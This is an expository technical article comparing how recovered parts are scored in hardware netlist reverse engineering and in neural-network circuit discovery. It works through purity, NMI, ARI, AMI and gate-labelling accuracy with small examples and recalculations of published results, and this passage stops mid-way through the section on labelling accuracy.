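# How recovered circuit parts are scored against a reference, in chips and in neural networks

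## Recovered parts, reference decompositions and what a score compares

Hardware reverse engineering reconstructs a chip's design from the finished device. Mechanistic interpretability studies how the internal components of a trained neural network produce its behaviour. In both fields, an analyst can list every gate of the chip or every weight of the network and still not know which of them belong together or what they do. Researchers therefore write programs that look for the parts. To test such a program, they often run it on a system that somebody has already divided into parts, then compute a score by comparing the program's output with that division, called the reference decomposition.

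Neither field has a standard score for recovered parts. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering and found that they use metrics that do not carry over from one method to another. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports much the same problem in neural networks.

### From a hardware description to a flat netlist

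Chip designers usually write text in a hardware description language, such as Verilog, instead of drawing gates. They divide the text into modules, each of which has one function and can contain other modules. A synthesis program turns this text into logic gates and wires. Some gates, such as AND and XOR, are combinational, which means their output depends only on their present inputs. Others keep a state. The most common of these is the flip-flop, which stores one bit. A register is a group of flip-flops that holds one data word, such as a 32-bit number.

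YosysHQ's *Synthesis starter*, a tutorial for the open-source synthesis program Yosys, follows a small memory buffer through synthesis. One of the buffer's modules counts through memory addresses. Yosys turns the addition in that module into an adder cell, the "if" statements into multiplexers (gates that pass on one of several inputs) and the stored address into a register. It then flattens the design, replacing the address counter's block with its contents and merging wires that ended at the block's border with the wires outside. Yosys does this for efficiency, because it can then simplify logic across the former border. YosysHQ's *Working with hierarchy* explains that a designer can exempt a module from flattening by marking it, but an analyst studying someone else's chip cannot assume the designer did so.

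The end product is a flat netlist, which lists gates and the wires between them without module boundaries or useful names. Klix, Albartus and colleagues (2023) explain in *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* that the netlist also no longer shows which gates work on the same multi-bit number, or the order of that number's bits. Synthesis may also merge logic from two modules into one gate, and it may duplicate a piece of logic that has to drive many others. A merged gate doesn't belong to a single module in the original design, which is a problem for any score that assumes it does.

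Their own case was a programmable chip in the iPhone 7. Its netlist had 5,046 gates, including 3,241 lookup tables (small programmable truth tables) and 1,342 flip-flops. Before the main analysis, they deleted 594 buffers and 353 duplicate gates, and separated 1,619 multiplexers from the lookup tables that contained them. Such clean-up changes which gates are included in a score that counts gates.

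Karadağ and colleagues describe a sequence of steps in which an analyst groups the gates, finds out what each group does, recovers the algorithm that the groups carry out together, and makes sense of that algorithm in its setting. Most published methods and most scores address the first two steps. *DANA Universal Dataflow Analysis for Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering* (Albartus, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) presents a typical grouping method, a program called DANA. DANA starts with every flip-flop in its own group, then merges and splits groups according to shared control signals and shared neighbours in the data flow until the grouping no longer changes. Each final group is a candidate register.

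### A neural network as a graph

A neural network has no lost source text to recover, because training sets its weights and nobody wrote down which components should do what. Researchers still describe it in a form that resembles a netlist. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the main components are attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and MLP blocks, which transform the information at each position. All of them read from and write to a shared channel called the residual stream. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this kind of analysis, treats the network as a computational graph in which the nodes are components and the edges are paths by which one component's output feeds another.

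These edges differ from the wires of a chip. Because the channel is shared, a component can feed components in any later layer, so even a small model has a great many edges. The researcher also decides what counts as a node, which may be a whole attention head, a single neuron, or a head at one position in the text. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists this definition of the graph among the choices that the result depends on.

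A neural circuit is a subgraph that carries out one task. The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The paper traces this ability, called indirect object identification (IOI), to 26 heads.

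Researchers do this work by ablation, which means replacing a component's output and observing how the model's answer changes. The replacement can be zero, but Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a baseline. They used averages instead, taken over sentences with three unrelated names, so that a head's output still indicated that a name was present but not which name it was. Researchers can also insert the component's output on a different input, which at least guarantees a value that the component really produces.

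A program can also use ablation to select the parts of a circuit. ACDC, an algorithm from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), starts at the model's output and works backwards, ablating each node's incoming edges one at a time. It restores an edge only if ablating it changes the model's predictions by more than a set threshold. For a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a year with a later one, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. The result can depend on which values replace the ablated ones. On two compiled transformers, whose weights come from a known program, ACDC did poorly with values from other inputs but recovered the intended neural circuit perfectly with zeros.

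### Three forms of output

The outputs take three forms. DANA returns a partition, in which every element belongs to exactly one group. Another family of methods, which Karadağ and colleagues also describe, returns a labelling, which gives every element a function, such as the operation (addition, for example) that a gate belongs to. ACDC selects edges and returns a subgraph, which keeps some nodes and edges and drops the rest.

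A small example shows how they differ. A netlist is a graph too, with gates as nodes and wires as edges, so one drawing can serve both fields. The example has eight elements, which store two 2-bit numbers, A and B, add them, and check whether they are equal. Each element handles one bit of one operation to keep the drawing small.

| Element | What it does | Group | Label | Needed to check whether A = B? |
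|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stores the low bit of A | I | register | yes |
| 2 | stores the high bit of A | I | register | yes |
| 3 | stores the low bit of B | II | register | yes |
| 4 | stores the high bit of B | II | register | yes |
| 5 | adds the low bits | III | adder | no |
| 6 | adds the high bits and the carry | III | adder | no |
| 7 | compares the low bits | IV | comparator | yes |
| 8 | compares the high bits and combines the results | IV | comparator | yes |

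Ten edges connect them. The adder uses 1→5, 3→5, 2→6, 4→6 and the carry 5→6. The comparator uses 1→7, 3→7, 2→8, 4→8 and 7→8.

The partition records that elements 1 and 2 hold one number and elements 3 and 4 another. It does not record that group III adds, so an analyst who mistook that group for the comparator would submit the same partition. The labels record that group III adds, but not which elements hold the same number. Four elements labeled "register" could be two 2-bit registers, one 4-bit register, or a wrong pairing of 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. The subgraph for the equality check contains the wiring, which the other two forms lack, but it does not describe elements 5 and 6 or record that 1 and 2 belong to the same number.

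A list of nodes also contains less information than a list of nodes and edges. Suppose the task is addition and the two low bits are never both 1 in the test inputs. The carry 5→6 is then always 0, so ablating it with a value from another test input changes nothing, and the edge drops out of the neural circuit. Elements 5 and 6 both stay because each produces a bit of the sum, so the list of nodes is the same with or without the carry. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, work with edges for this reason in most of their tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) instead defines a neural circuit by its set of nodes and adds the relevant edges from the full graph, which would restore the carry.

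One form can sometimes substitute for another, though imperfectly. Grouping elements by label gives a partition, but it puts registers A and B in the same part. A published analysis may also contain several forms at once. Wang and colleagues selected 26 heads, sorted them into seven classes and named each class for its function. The ACDC experiments on the same task compare a program's selection with the edges of that analysis, or in a variant with its nodes, but not with the classes, so a program could score well without identifying what the heads do.

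### Comparing structure and testing behaviour

A structural score counts agreements between the recovered parts and a reference decomposition. Albartus and colleagues score DANA's groups this way against the registers of the original design. The method needs a reference, which for a chip can come from the design before synthesis, and for a neural network from an earlier analysis by hand or from a model built to a known plan. How far to trust that reference is a separate question.

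A behavioural score measures what the part does when it is run. For neural circuits, the usual measure is faithfulness. The researcher keeps the circuit, ablates the rest of the network, and compares the resulting outputs with those of the whole network. This requires no reference decomposition, because the standard is the whole network's behaviour. Hardware analysts can make a similar comparison with formal verification. Once they suspect that a group of gates is an adder, they can use a solver to prove that it computes the same function as a known adder, regardless of how the designer divided the chip into modules.

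Mueller and colleagues score circuits in ordinary language models by faithfulness because the true circuit is unknown. To compare structure, they trained a separate model to implement a known circuit. The ACDC paper uses both kinds of score, partly because its reference circuits came from human analysts who had acknowledged gaps in their understanding.

The two kinds of score can disagree. In the eight-element graph, a program that returned all eight elements as the equality checker would pass any behavioural test, although two of them have nothing to do with the task. A behavioural test can also miss omissions. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over when the researcher ablates the heads that normally copy the name. A selection that included the backups but left out the regular heads might still answer correctly, even though the intact model uses the regular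 heads. Geng and colleagues also found that faithfulness, a behavioural score, is sometimes higher for whichever of two equal-sized neural circuits reproduces the model's answers less well on new inputs.

### Positives, precision, recall and entropy

Most structural scores for subgraphs start from a simple count. Suppose the reference is the five comparator edges and a program returns four edges: 1→7, 3→7, 7→8 and 5→6.

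- A true positive is an item that the program returned and the reference contains. Here there are 3.
- A false positive is an item that the program returned and the reference lacks. Here there is 1, the carry 5→6.
- A false negative is a reference item that the program missed. Here there are 2, namely 2→8 and 4→8.
- A true negative is an item absent from both. The remaining 4 adder edges are true negatives.

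Precision is the share of returned items that are in the reference, true positives / (true positives + false positives), here 3/4 = 0.75. Recall is the share of reference items that the program returned, true positives / (true positives + false negatives), here 3/5 = 0.6.

It is easy to raise either precision or recall alone. A program that returned only the edge 1→7 would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, and one that returned all ten edges would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. All 68 edges that ACDC kept for the year task belonged to the neural circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand. Its precision was therefore perfect, but precision doesn't measure how much of that circuit ACDC missed.

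Scores for partitions need a different quantity, because a group has no fixed name that a program could get right or wrong. Entropy measures how much uncertainty there is about the group of an element drawn at random. If pᵢ is the share of all elements in group i, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

For the four pairs in the example, every share is 1/4 and H = 4 × (1/4) × 2 = 2 bits, so two yes-or-no questions are enough to find an element's group. One group of all eight elements has an entropy of 0 bits, and eight groups of one have 3 bits. Entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups, so the senseless partition {1,5}, {2,6}, {3,7}, {4,8} also has 2 bits. Entropy is therefore useful for scoring only when a formula combines it with a measure of what two partitions share.

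### Which mistakes does a score register?

For every score in the following sections, it matters which mistakes lower it and which leave it unchanged. False positives, for example, never lower recall. *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods in IC Reverse Engineering* (Azriel, Speith and colleagues, 2021) describes a weakness of any count of correctly identified gates. Regular arithmetic structures often make up most of a chip and are comparatively easy to find, so a program can get the small, irregular control logic wrong and lose very little of its score, even though that logic probably carries more of the information.

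A reasonable-looking comparison can miss a total failure. In *Register Aggregation for Hardware Decompilation*, Rao and Sisco (2024) recover registers by grouping flip-flops with a common enable signal, then compare the number and widths of the recovered registers with those in the source code. If a program pairs element 1 with 3 and element 2 with 4 in the eight-element graph, it recovers two registers of two bits each. Their number and widths match the source code, even though neither register exists there.

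## Scoring groupings of gates with purity, mutual information and pair counts

Other early measures were about as lenient as comparing the number and widths of registers. Most counted either the gates that a program had placed in some module or the words (groups of bits that hold one value) that it had found in full. *The Old Frontier of Reverse Engineering* (Meade, Shamsi and colleagues, 2018) argued that such counts can make a flawed method look good. It proposed normalized mutual information (NMI), a score from clustering statistics that later hardware papers adopted. NMI avoids the worst faults of the early counts, but its own faults affect how the published results should be read.

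### Coverage and complete words

Coverage is the share of a netlist's gates that a program has assigned to some module. Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues used it in *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses* (2013) to evaluate algorithms that look for small repeated functions, such as one bit of an adder, and join them into larger components. Coverage ranged from 45% to 93% on eight test netlists and was 68% on a large system-on-chip (a chip that combines several processors and controllers).

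The 68% figure applies to a netlist that the researchers had already reduced by removing buffers, delays and paired inverters, which cut the chip's combinational elements from 375,090 to 168,730. If 68% of these remained covered, that is about 115,000 elements, or 31% of the original number. Two teams that simplified the netlist differently would therefore report different coverage for the same finding.

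Coverage is measured without a reference decomposition. A gate counts if it is in any inferred module, whether or not the designer put it there, and Meade and colleagues object that nobody can tell how much of the 68% is correct. Subramanyan and colleagues do match small pieces of logic by the function they compute, so the labels have some support, though the boundaries between modules have less. Different algorithms may assign the same gates to different modules, so a final step chooses among the overlapping modules. One version of this step chooses the set that covers the most elements, so the program optimises the same quantity that its evaluation reports. Large structures also strongly affect coverage. In the chip's video controller, a detector written for that design found one structure of more than 12,000 gates, while many of the other modules had only tens.

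The count of complete words does use a reference. A word counts as found if all its bits are in one recovered group. If a program merges all the bits of words A and B into one group, both words count as found, although the program has lost the division between them. A single group containing every flip-flop on the chip would get a perfect count. Meade and colleagues raise this problem about a 2015 method by Tashjian and Davoodi, who reported the percentages of full words and fragments it found. Meade and colleagues could not establish whether that evaluation took merging into account. A stricter count could require the group to match the word exactly, but it would then score a 32-bit register with one bit missing the same as a register the program missed completely.

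### Purity

Purity registers the merging that a count of complete words ignores. Suppose there are n elements, and nᵢⱼ of them are in both recovered group i and reference group j. For each recovered group, one finds the reference group that supplies the most elements, adds up these largest overlaps, and divides by n:

purity = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ nᵢⱼ.

In the eight-element example, the reference groups are {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6} and {7,8}. If a program merges the two registers into {1,2,3,4} and recovers the other two groups correctly, each of its three groups has a largest overlap of 2 with a reference group, so purity is (2 + 2 + 2)/8 = 0.75.

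Splitting a group never lowers purity. A program that put every element in its own group would have a purity of 1, the same as the correct answer. Albartus and colleagues point this out, so they report purity for DANA only together with NMI.

### Normalized mutual information

Mutual information measures how much an element's group in one partition reduces the uncertainty about its group in the other. If aᵢ is the size of recovered group i and bⱼ the size of reference group j, then

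I = Σᵢⱼ (nᵢⱼ/n) log₂ [n nᵢⱼ / (aᵢ bⱼ)],

where empty overlaps contribute nothing. NMI divides this by the average of the two entropies:

NMI = 2I / (H(recovered) + H(reference)).

NMI is 1 for identical partitions and 0 when neither partition contains any information about the other. The base of the logarithm cancels out. In the example with the merged registers, the reference has an entropy of 2 bits and the recovered partition has 1.5 bits. An element's reference group determines its recovered group, so the mutual information is also 1.5 bits, and NMI is (2 × 1.5)/(2 + 1.5) = 0.86.

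The formula printed in the paper by Meade and colleagues has an error, so it can't be used to recompute published scores. They take it from a 2005 paper by Danon and colleagues, but their printed entropy uses the logarithm of each group's size without dividing that size by the total. With this formula, comparing the eight-element reference with itself gives −2 instead of 1. Their published scores lie between 0 and 1, so the error is probably a misprint and not a mistake in their calculations. *Experiments on Comparing Graph Clusterings*, by Delling, Gaertler and colleagues, has the formula with the division included.

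NMI also has more than one formula. *Transformation of Biological Networks into Images via Semantic Cartography* (2025) divides by the arithmetic mean of the entropies, as above, and notes that scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, does the same. *Complex Networks and the Drug Repositioning Problem* (2026) divides by the geometric mean, √(H(recovered) × H(reference)). The two versions agree when the entropies are equal, but the geometric version is higher when one partition is much coarser than the other.

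### Counting pairs

The Rand index instead measures the share of element pairs on which two partitions agree, meaning that both put the two elements together or both keep them apart. Eight elements form 28 pairs, and the reference puts 4 of those pairs together. Merging the two registers adds 4 wrong pairs, such as 1 with 3, so the partitions agree on 24 of 28 pairs and the index is 0.86.

Most of this agreement is trivial, because in any partition with many small groups most pairs are apart. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance. Let S be the number of pairs that both partitions put together, A the number that the reference puts together, B the number that the program puts together, and M the number of all pairs. If one shuffled the elements at random but kept the group sizes, the expected value of S would be E = AB/M. Then

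ARI = (S − E) / (½(A + B) − E).

For the merged registers, S = 4, A = 4, B = 8 and M = 28, so E = 1.14 and ARI = 2.86/4.86 = 0.59.

| Recovered groups | Purity | NMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3,4}, {5,6}, {7,8} | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| {1}, {2}, {3,4}, {5,6}, {7,8} | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| eight groups of one | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| {1,5}, {2,6}, {3,7}, {4,8} | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.17 |
| one group of eight | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

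The partition {1,5}, {2,6}, {3,7}, {4,8} contains no correct pairs, yet its NMI is 0.5. Knowing that an element is in {1,5} narrows its reference group from four possibilities to two, which is one bit out of two. Small groups always narrow the possibilities this way, even if they are random.

### DANA's scores on nine designs

Albartus and colleagues tested DANA on five cryptographic cores, three processors and OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. They synthesized each design twice, with Synopsys for a custom chip and with Vivado for a programmable one. The 18 netlists each had between 151 and 22,134 flip-flops. They built the reference by grouping flip-flops according to the register names in the source code. They ran DANA once without further information and once in a "steered" mode that prioritizes groups of the sizes an analyst might expect from a datasheet.

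| Netlist | NMI, plain | Purity, plain | NMI, steered | Purity, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES, Synopsys | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| AES, Vivado | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| DES, both tools | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| SHA-3, Synopsys | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| SHA-3, Vivado | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| ibex processor, Synopsys | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| OpenTitan, Synopsys | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
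| OpenTitan, Vivado | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

Without steering, 12 of the 18 netlists reached at least 0.90 on both scores. Changing only the synthesis tool raised the SHA-3 score from 0.67 to 0.94, so a score measures how well a program does on a particular netlist, not on a design in general.

Albartus and colleagues examined the two lowest results. DES is an old encryption standard that repeats the same step in 16 rounds. In their version, each round has its own hardware, with a 56-bit register for the key and two 32-bit registers for the halves of the data. DANA merged the three registers of each round into one 120-bit group. It normally uses clock and control signals to tell registers apart, but all flip-flops in this design share the same ones. Albartus and colleagues argue that the output is not wrong, because it shows all 16 rounds in the correct order. In steered mode, DANA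 separated the three registers, and an analyst could recognise the typical structure of DES.

In the SHA-3 core, which computes a cryptographic hash, DANA recovered the main 1,600-bit register intact but split a second register into a chain of pieces, most of them 32 bits wide. Purity stays near 1 because the pieces contain almost no bits from other registers, but NMI drops because the register is split. An analyst could still see that the pieces connect only to each other and to the main register, and would probably treat them as one unit.

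These are fair arguments about usefulness, and they also limit what the scores can be used for. Albartus and colleagues conclude that high values of both scores reliably indicate good recovery, but that somewhat lower values do not reliably indicate either good or bad recovery.

### Rebuilding the DES and SHA-3 scores

The DES result is regular enough to recalculate by hand. Sixteen rounds of 120 bits make up 1,920 of the 1,976 flip-flops in the netlist. The largest reference register in each merged group has 56 bits, so purity is 56/120 = 0.47.

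The recovered partition has 16 equal groups, so its entropy is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The reference also divides each round into three registers, with shares of 56/120, 32/120 and 32/120, which adds 1.53 bits. The mutual information is 4 bits, because the output identifies an element's round but not its register. NMI is therefore 8/(4 + 5.53) = 0.84. Both results are within 0.01 of the published ones, so the merging explains almost the whole score.

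ARI is much lower. DANA's groups put 114,240 pairs together, and only 40,512 of them belong together, which gives an ARI of 0.51.

The size of the gap depends on the number of rounds. With r rounds,

NMI = 2 log₂ r / (2 log₂ r + 1.53).

The mistake always loses 1.53 bits, but the information about the round grows with r, so the loss becomes a smaller part of the total.

| Rounds, with the same merging in each | Purity | NMI | ARI |
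|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| 16 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| 128 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

A program that never separates key from data would get an NMI of 0.57 on a short pipeline and 0.90 on a long one. ARI also rises at first as the pipeline gets longer, but levels off at about 0.52, and purity does not change. So an NMI of 0.90 on one chip and 0.57 on another is not evidence that the program did better on the first.

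The same method approximates the SHA-3 result. The published diagram shows the intact 1,600-bit register and pieces that total 576 bits. Treating the pieces as 18 groups of 32 bits and ignoring the few small registers gives an NMI of 0.60 and an ARI of 0.86. Counting the remaining 69 flip-flops as correctly grouped raises NMI to 0.67, the published value, and ARI to 0.88.

The two scores therefore rank DANA's results in opposite orders. DES scores higher than SHA-3 on NMI (0.84 against 0.67) but much lower on ARI (0.51 against about 0.87). This happens because the number of pairs in a register grows with the square of its width. The 1,600-bit register contains about 1.28 million pairs and the 576-bit register 165,600, so ARI changes little when the smaller one is split up. A chip's control logic often uses registers of a few bits, which contribute almost nothing to ARI. NMI gives them more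 weight, though still in proportion to their size.

### The score of an untouched netlist

The row with eight groups of one in the earlier table has an NMI of 0.80, although the program in that row has done nothing. The effect is general. If every flip-flop is a group of its own, the recovered partition has an entropy of ln n, here in natural logarithms. Knowing the flip-flop means knowing its register, so the mutual information equals the entropy H of the reference, and

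NMI = 2H / (H + ln n).

Meade and colleagues do not report this baseline, though they mention the opposite case, in which a single group containing everything scores 0. The baseline can be calculated from their paper, which lists the number of flip-flops and the entropy of the reference for each of four netlists: an AES encryption core, the MSP430 and MC8051 microcontrollers, and an RSA encryption core.

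They compared four methods. A simple one groups flip-flops that share control signals. REWIND picks a flip-flop and adds others whose preceding logic looks similar. REBUS starts from words that the analyst knows at the inputs and follows them through the netlist. REPCA describes each signal by structural properties, such as the number of gates before and after it, and groups signals whose descriptions are close. The depth in the table is the number of levels of preceding logic that REBUS compares. The REBUS scores are averages over a range of similarity thresholds.

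| Netlist | Flip-flops | Reference entropy | NMI with every flip-flop alone (calculated) | REBUS, depth 2 | REBUS, depth 6 | Control signals, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 6,720 | 5.36 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| MSP430 | 734 | 4.33 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| MC8051 | 578 | 4.47 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| RSA | 295 | 2.53 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.90 |

The calculated column assumes that the published entropies use natural logarithms, which the paper does not state. This is plausible because the MC8051 is an 8-bit microcontroller, and an entropy of 4.47 would then correspond to 87 equal registers of 6 or 7 bits. With base-2 logarithms, it would correspond to 22 equal registers of about 26 bits.

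At depth 6, REBUS scores within 0.01 of the baseline on all four netlists. As the depth increases, its score moves towards the baseline from both sides, up on the MC8051 and down on RSA. This would be expected if a stricter comparison of the preceding logic left most flip-flops ungrouped. Very different partitions can have the same NMI, so the scores do not prove that this happened. But one cannot conclude from them that REBUS recovered much either, and Meade and colleagues recommend it partly because of these scores. REWIND and REPCA averaged below the baseline on the three larger netlists. On RSA, grouping by control signals scored 0.90, well above 0.62, so it must reflect real structure.

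A grouping can score below the baseline and still be more useful than an untouched netlist. An analyst would surely prefer DANA's 120-bit groups for DES to 1,920 ungrouped flip-flops. NMI penalizes splitting so lightly that a method that groups aggressively and makes some mistakes can score below one that hardly groups at all.

The baseline also differs greatly between designs. It is 0.67 for the simplified DES netlist, where DANA scores 0.84. It is only 0.14 for the simplified SHA-3 netlist, because two large registers have little entropy. DANA's lowest score, 0.67 for SHA-3, is therefore much further above the baseline than its score for DES.

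A fixed threshold for a good NMI therefore makes little sense. *Word-Level Structure Identification In FPGA Designs Using Cell Proximity Information* (Nathamuni-Venkatesan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) groups the elements of programmable chips by physical distance and similar structure, and treats an NMI of 0.5 or more as a sign that its program has inferred the design's hierarchy to a significant degree. All four baselines from Meade and colleagues' netlists are above 0.5. The 2023 paper's method averages 0.73 over 13 designs, using the distance and similarity thresholds that gave the highest NMI on those same designs.

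Nathamuni-Venkatesan and colleagues also publish the pair counts behind their results. ARI calculated from these counts ranges from 0.06 to 0.39 and averages 0.21. In their table, they instead report pair accuracy, which is the unadjusted Rand index and averages 0.97.

The floating-point adder in their set has an NMI of 0.63, a pair accuracy of 0.93 and an ARI of 0.08. The program found only 5% of the pairs that belong together, and about half of the pairs it put together were correct. Pair accuracy is high because most pairs belong apart, and leaving every element ungrouped would also have given 0.93. On the other 12 designs, the program put more wrong pairs together than right ones, so leaving every element ungrouped would have given a slightly higher pair accuracy.

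### Correcting mutual information for chance

Adjusted mutual information (AMI) applies the same idea to NMI that turns the Rand index into ARI. One calculates the mutual information that would result on average if the elements were shuffled at random among groups of the same sizes, and subtracts it:

AMI = (I − E[I]) / (½(H(recovered) + H(reference)) − E[I]).

The eight-element example is small enough to calculate the chance average exactly. Four pairs drawn at random share an average of 1.14 bits with the reference, for an NMI of 0.57. The senseless partition {1,5}, {2,6}, {3,7}, {4,8} shares only 1 bit. Its AMI is (1 − 1.14)/(2 − 1.14) = −0.17, slightly worse than the average random pairing.

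AMI solves the problem of the untouched netlist by giving it a score of 0. When every flip-flop is in its own group, shuffling changes nothing, so the expected mutual information equals the actual value. ARI is also 0 in this case, because the output contains no pairs.

AMI does not help with the DES result, because large groups share little information by chance (roughly 0.3 bits here, compared with the 4 bits that DANA recovered). The correction is therefore small, and AMI is still about 0.83. Like NMI, AMI also rises with the number of rounds. If a hardware paper replaced NMI with AMI, chance groupings would score about zero, but a program could still merge every key register with its data registers and score above 0.8. ARI penalizes that mistake more clearly, but it depends strongly on the widest registers.

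Random shuffling is also a simple model of error, because programs that group gates tend to confuse registers that share a clock, an enable signal or a place in the data flow, as DANA did in DES. A program can score far above chance by recovering these shared properties, even if it has not found the registers themselves.

### Scores that take the wiring into account

Purity, NMI, ARI and AMI use only the lists of group members, so removing or replacing all the wires in a netlist would not change these scores. Delling and colleagues considered this a basic weakness when the elements are nodes of a graph, and constructed versions that depend on the edges.

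They changed the pair counts to include only pairs that an edge connects. For mutual information, they draw the end of a random edge instead of a random element, which gives more weight to elements with many connections. They designed both scores to equal the ordinary ones when every element connects to every other.

The eight-element graph shows how this affects netlists. The ordinary scores fall by the same amount whether register A is merged with register B or with the adder. A Rand index over connected pairs is 1.0 for the first mistake, because none of the ten edges runs between A and B, and 0.8 for the second, because two edges, 1→5 and 2→6, run between A and the adder.

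The connected-pair version is a poor choice for registers because the bits of a register usually have no direct connection to each other. In an idealised DES pipeline, each round feeds only the next, so merging the registers within a round would not lower the score. The version suits larger modules better because they contain many internal wires. Weighting NMI by connections has a milder effect. Merging the two registers gives a weighted NMI of 0.89, and merging the adder with the comparator, whose elements have more connections, gives 0.82. Ordinary NMI is 0.86 for both merges.

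Delling and colleagues tested their measures on artificial graphs of 1,000 nodes. They compared the grouping built into each graph with a random grouping, and two random groupings with each other. They gradually added edges until the built-in grouping lost its significance. The ordinary measures hardly distinguished the two kinds of comparison. Only two of the new measures did, the Rand index over connected pairs and a measure based on how many edges one would have to add or delete to turn the groups into separate, fully connected clusters. The edge-based versions of ARI and NMI behaved almost like the originals. These graphs were not netlists, but the results give little reason to expect that weighting NMI by connections would change the ranking of netlist programs much.

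### Judging a partition by its use

The calculations above give a practical reason to report several scores. Reporting purity together with ARI or AMI would reveal both the merging in DES and an output that leaves most flip-flops ungrouped, and the ungrouped baseline is trivial to compute. Azriel and colleagues called for common evaluation metrics in 2021, and Karadağ and colleagues now recommend that researchers use several established metrics, publish their evaluation scripts and tie the metrics to practical use. Karadağ and colleagues tried to reproduce published results in hardware reverse engineering and succeeded for 7 of the 18 papers they could test. For some of the others, the scoring programs were missing.

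In *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026) judge groupings of gates entirely by their use, without needing the original design. They divide a netlist into pieces and have a language model rewrite each piece as register-transfer-level (RTL) code, the kind of description a designer would write. A formal tool checks that the code behaves exactly like the gates. Since a literal copy of the gates would pass this check, they also require the rewrite to remove more than 60% of the netlist's Boolean operators.

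They compared five ways of dividing two benchmark designs of 890 and 1,235 gates, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the model. Two of them, a minimum-cut partition and the Leiden algorithm, look for groups with many internal wires and few external ones. This approach is common, and Karadağ and colleagues list several published methods that assume connections are denser within modules than between them. Neither partition led to a successful recovery in any of 12 runs, and the resulting code had at most 30% fewer operators. When the pieces were of equal size, the code stayed close to a copy of the gates. Cutting the netlist at individual registers removed between 33% and 49% of the operators on the smaller design.

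The successful method groups related flip-flops, much as DANA does, then collects all the logic that determines each group's next value. With these pieces, the model succeeded in 5 of 6 runs on the smaller design and all 3 on the larger one. Efe and colleagues attribute this to the pieces being complete functions, not to their size, since the equal-sized partition had pieces of similar size and received a similar number of checks.

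Such a test measures more than the partition. In the final version of their system, where several agents work in parallel, the same model with the same kind of pieces succeeded in only 1 of 3 runs on the smaller design and none of 3 on the larger. The difficulty arose because a gate that influences several registers is copied into several pieces, and the duplicated logic survived the clean-up. This copying also means that the successful pieces overlap, so they are not a partition and the usual forms of purity, NMI and ARI cannot score them.

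## Accuracy of gate-by-gate labels

The scores above apply to partitions, which group gates without identifying what each group does. Labelling programs give each gate a type, such as adder, multiplier or control logic, from a fixed list. Their usual score is gate-level labelling accuracy, the share of gates that receive the correct type.

*GNN-RE* (Alrahis, Sengupta and colleagues, 2021) reports an average accuracy of 98.82% for a program of the same name. Other groups have since retrained the program or used it for comparison.

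### How the program labels a gate

GNN-RE describes each gate with 33 numbers, which record its connections to the chip's external inputs and outputs, how many inputs and outputs the gate itself has, and how many gates of each kind (NAND, inverter and so on) lie within two wires of it. A graph neural network then updates these numbers over several layers, each of which combines a gate's numbers with those of its neighbours, using weights set during training. The last layer calculates a probability for each module type, and the gate is labelled with the most probable one. GNN-RE has no separate step for finding modules, so module boundaries are wherever the label changes.

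Training and scoring both require netlists with known labels, but flattening normally erases the record of which module each gate came from. In *Wrong Code, Right Structure*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) keep this information by protecting each design's module boundaries during synthesis, then flattening the netlist and copying each module's type onto its gates. In *Graph Neural Network based Netlist Operator Detection under Circuit Rewriting*, Zhao and Shamsi (2022) instead make the synthesis program preserve the wires that carry each operation's input and output words. They trace the netlist backwards from an output word to the input words and give every gate on the way that operation's label.

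Both methods give each gate exactly one correct label, but only because they stop the synthesis program from merging logic across the protected boundaries. The resulting netlists are probably tidier than many that analysts recover from real chips.

### Accuracy, micro-F1 and macro-F1

Add-Mul-Sub, one of the datasets that Alrahis and colleagues built, has designs with one adder, one multiplier, two subtractors and some control logic. They publish only percentages for it, but the counts below, for the 1,111 test gates, reproduce all of them.

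| Type | Gates of this type | Gates given this label | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 767 | 768 | 765 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Subtractor | 188 | 174 | 174 | 100% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Control | 81 | 88 | 80 | 90.9% | 98.8% | 94.7% |
| Adder | 75 | 81 | 70 | 86.4% | 93.3% | 89.7% |

Accuracy is 1,089/1,111 = 98.0%. F1 combines the precision and recall of one type:

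F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

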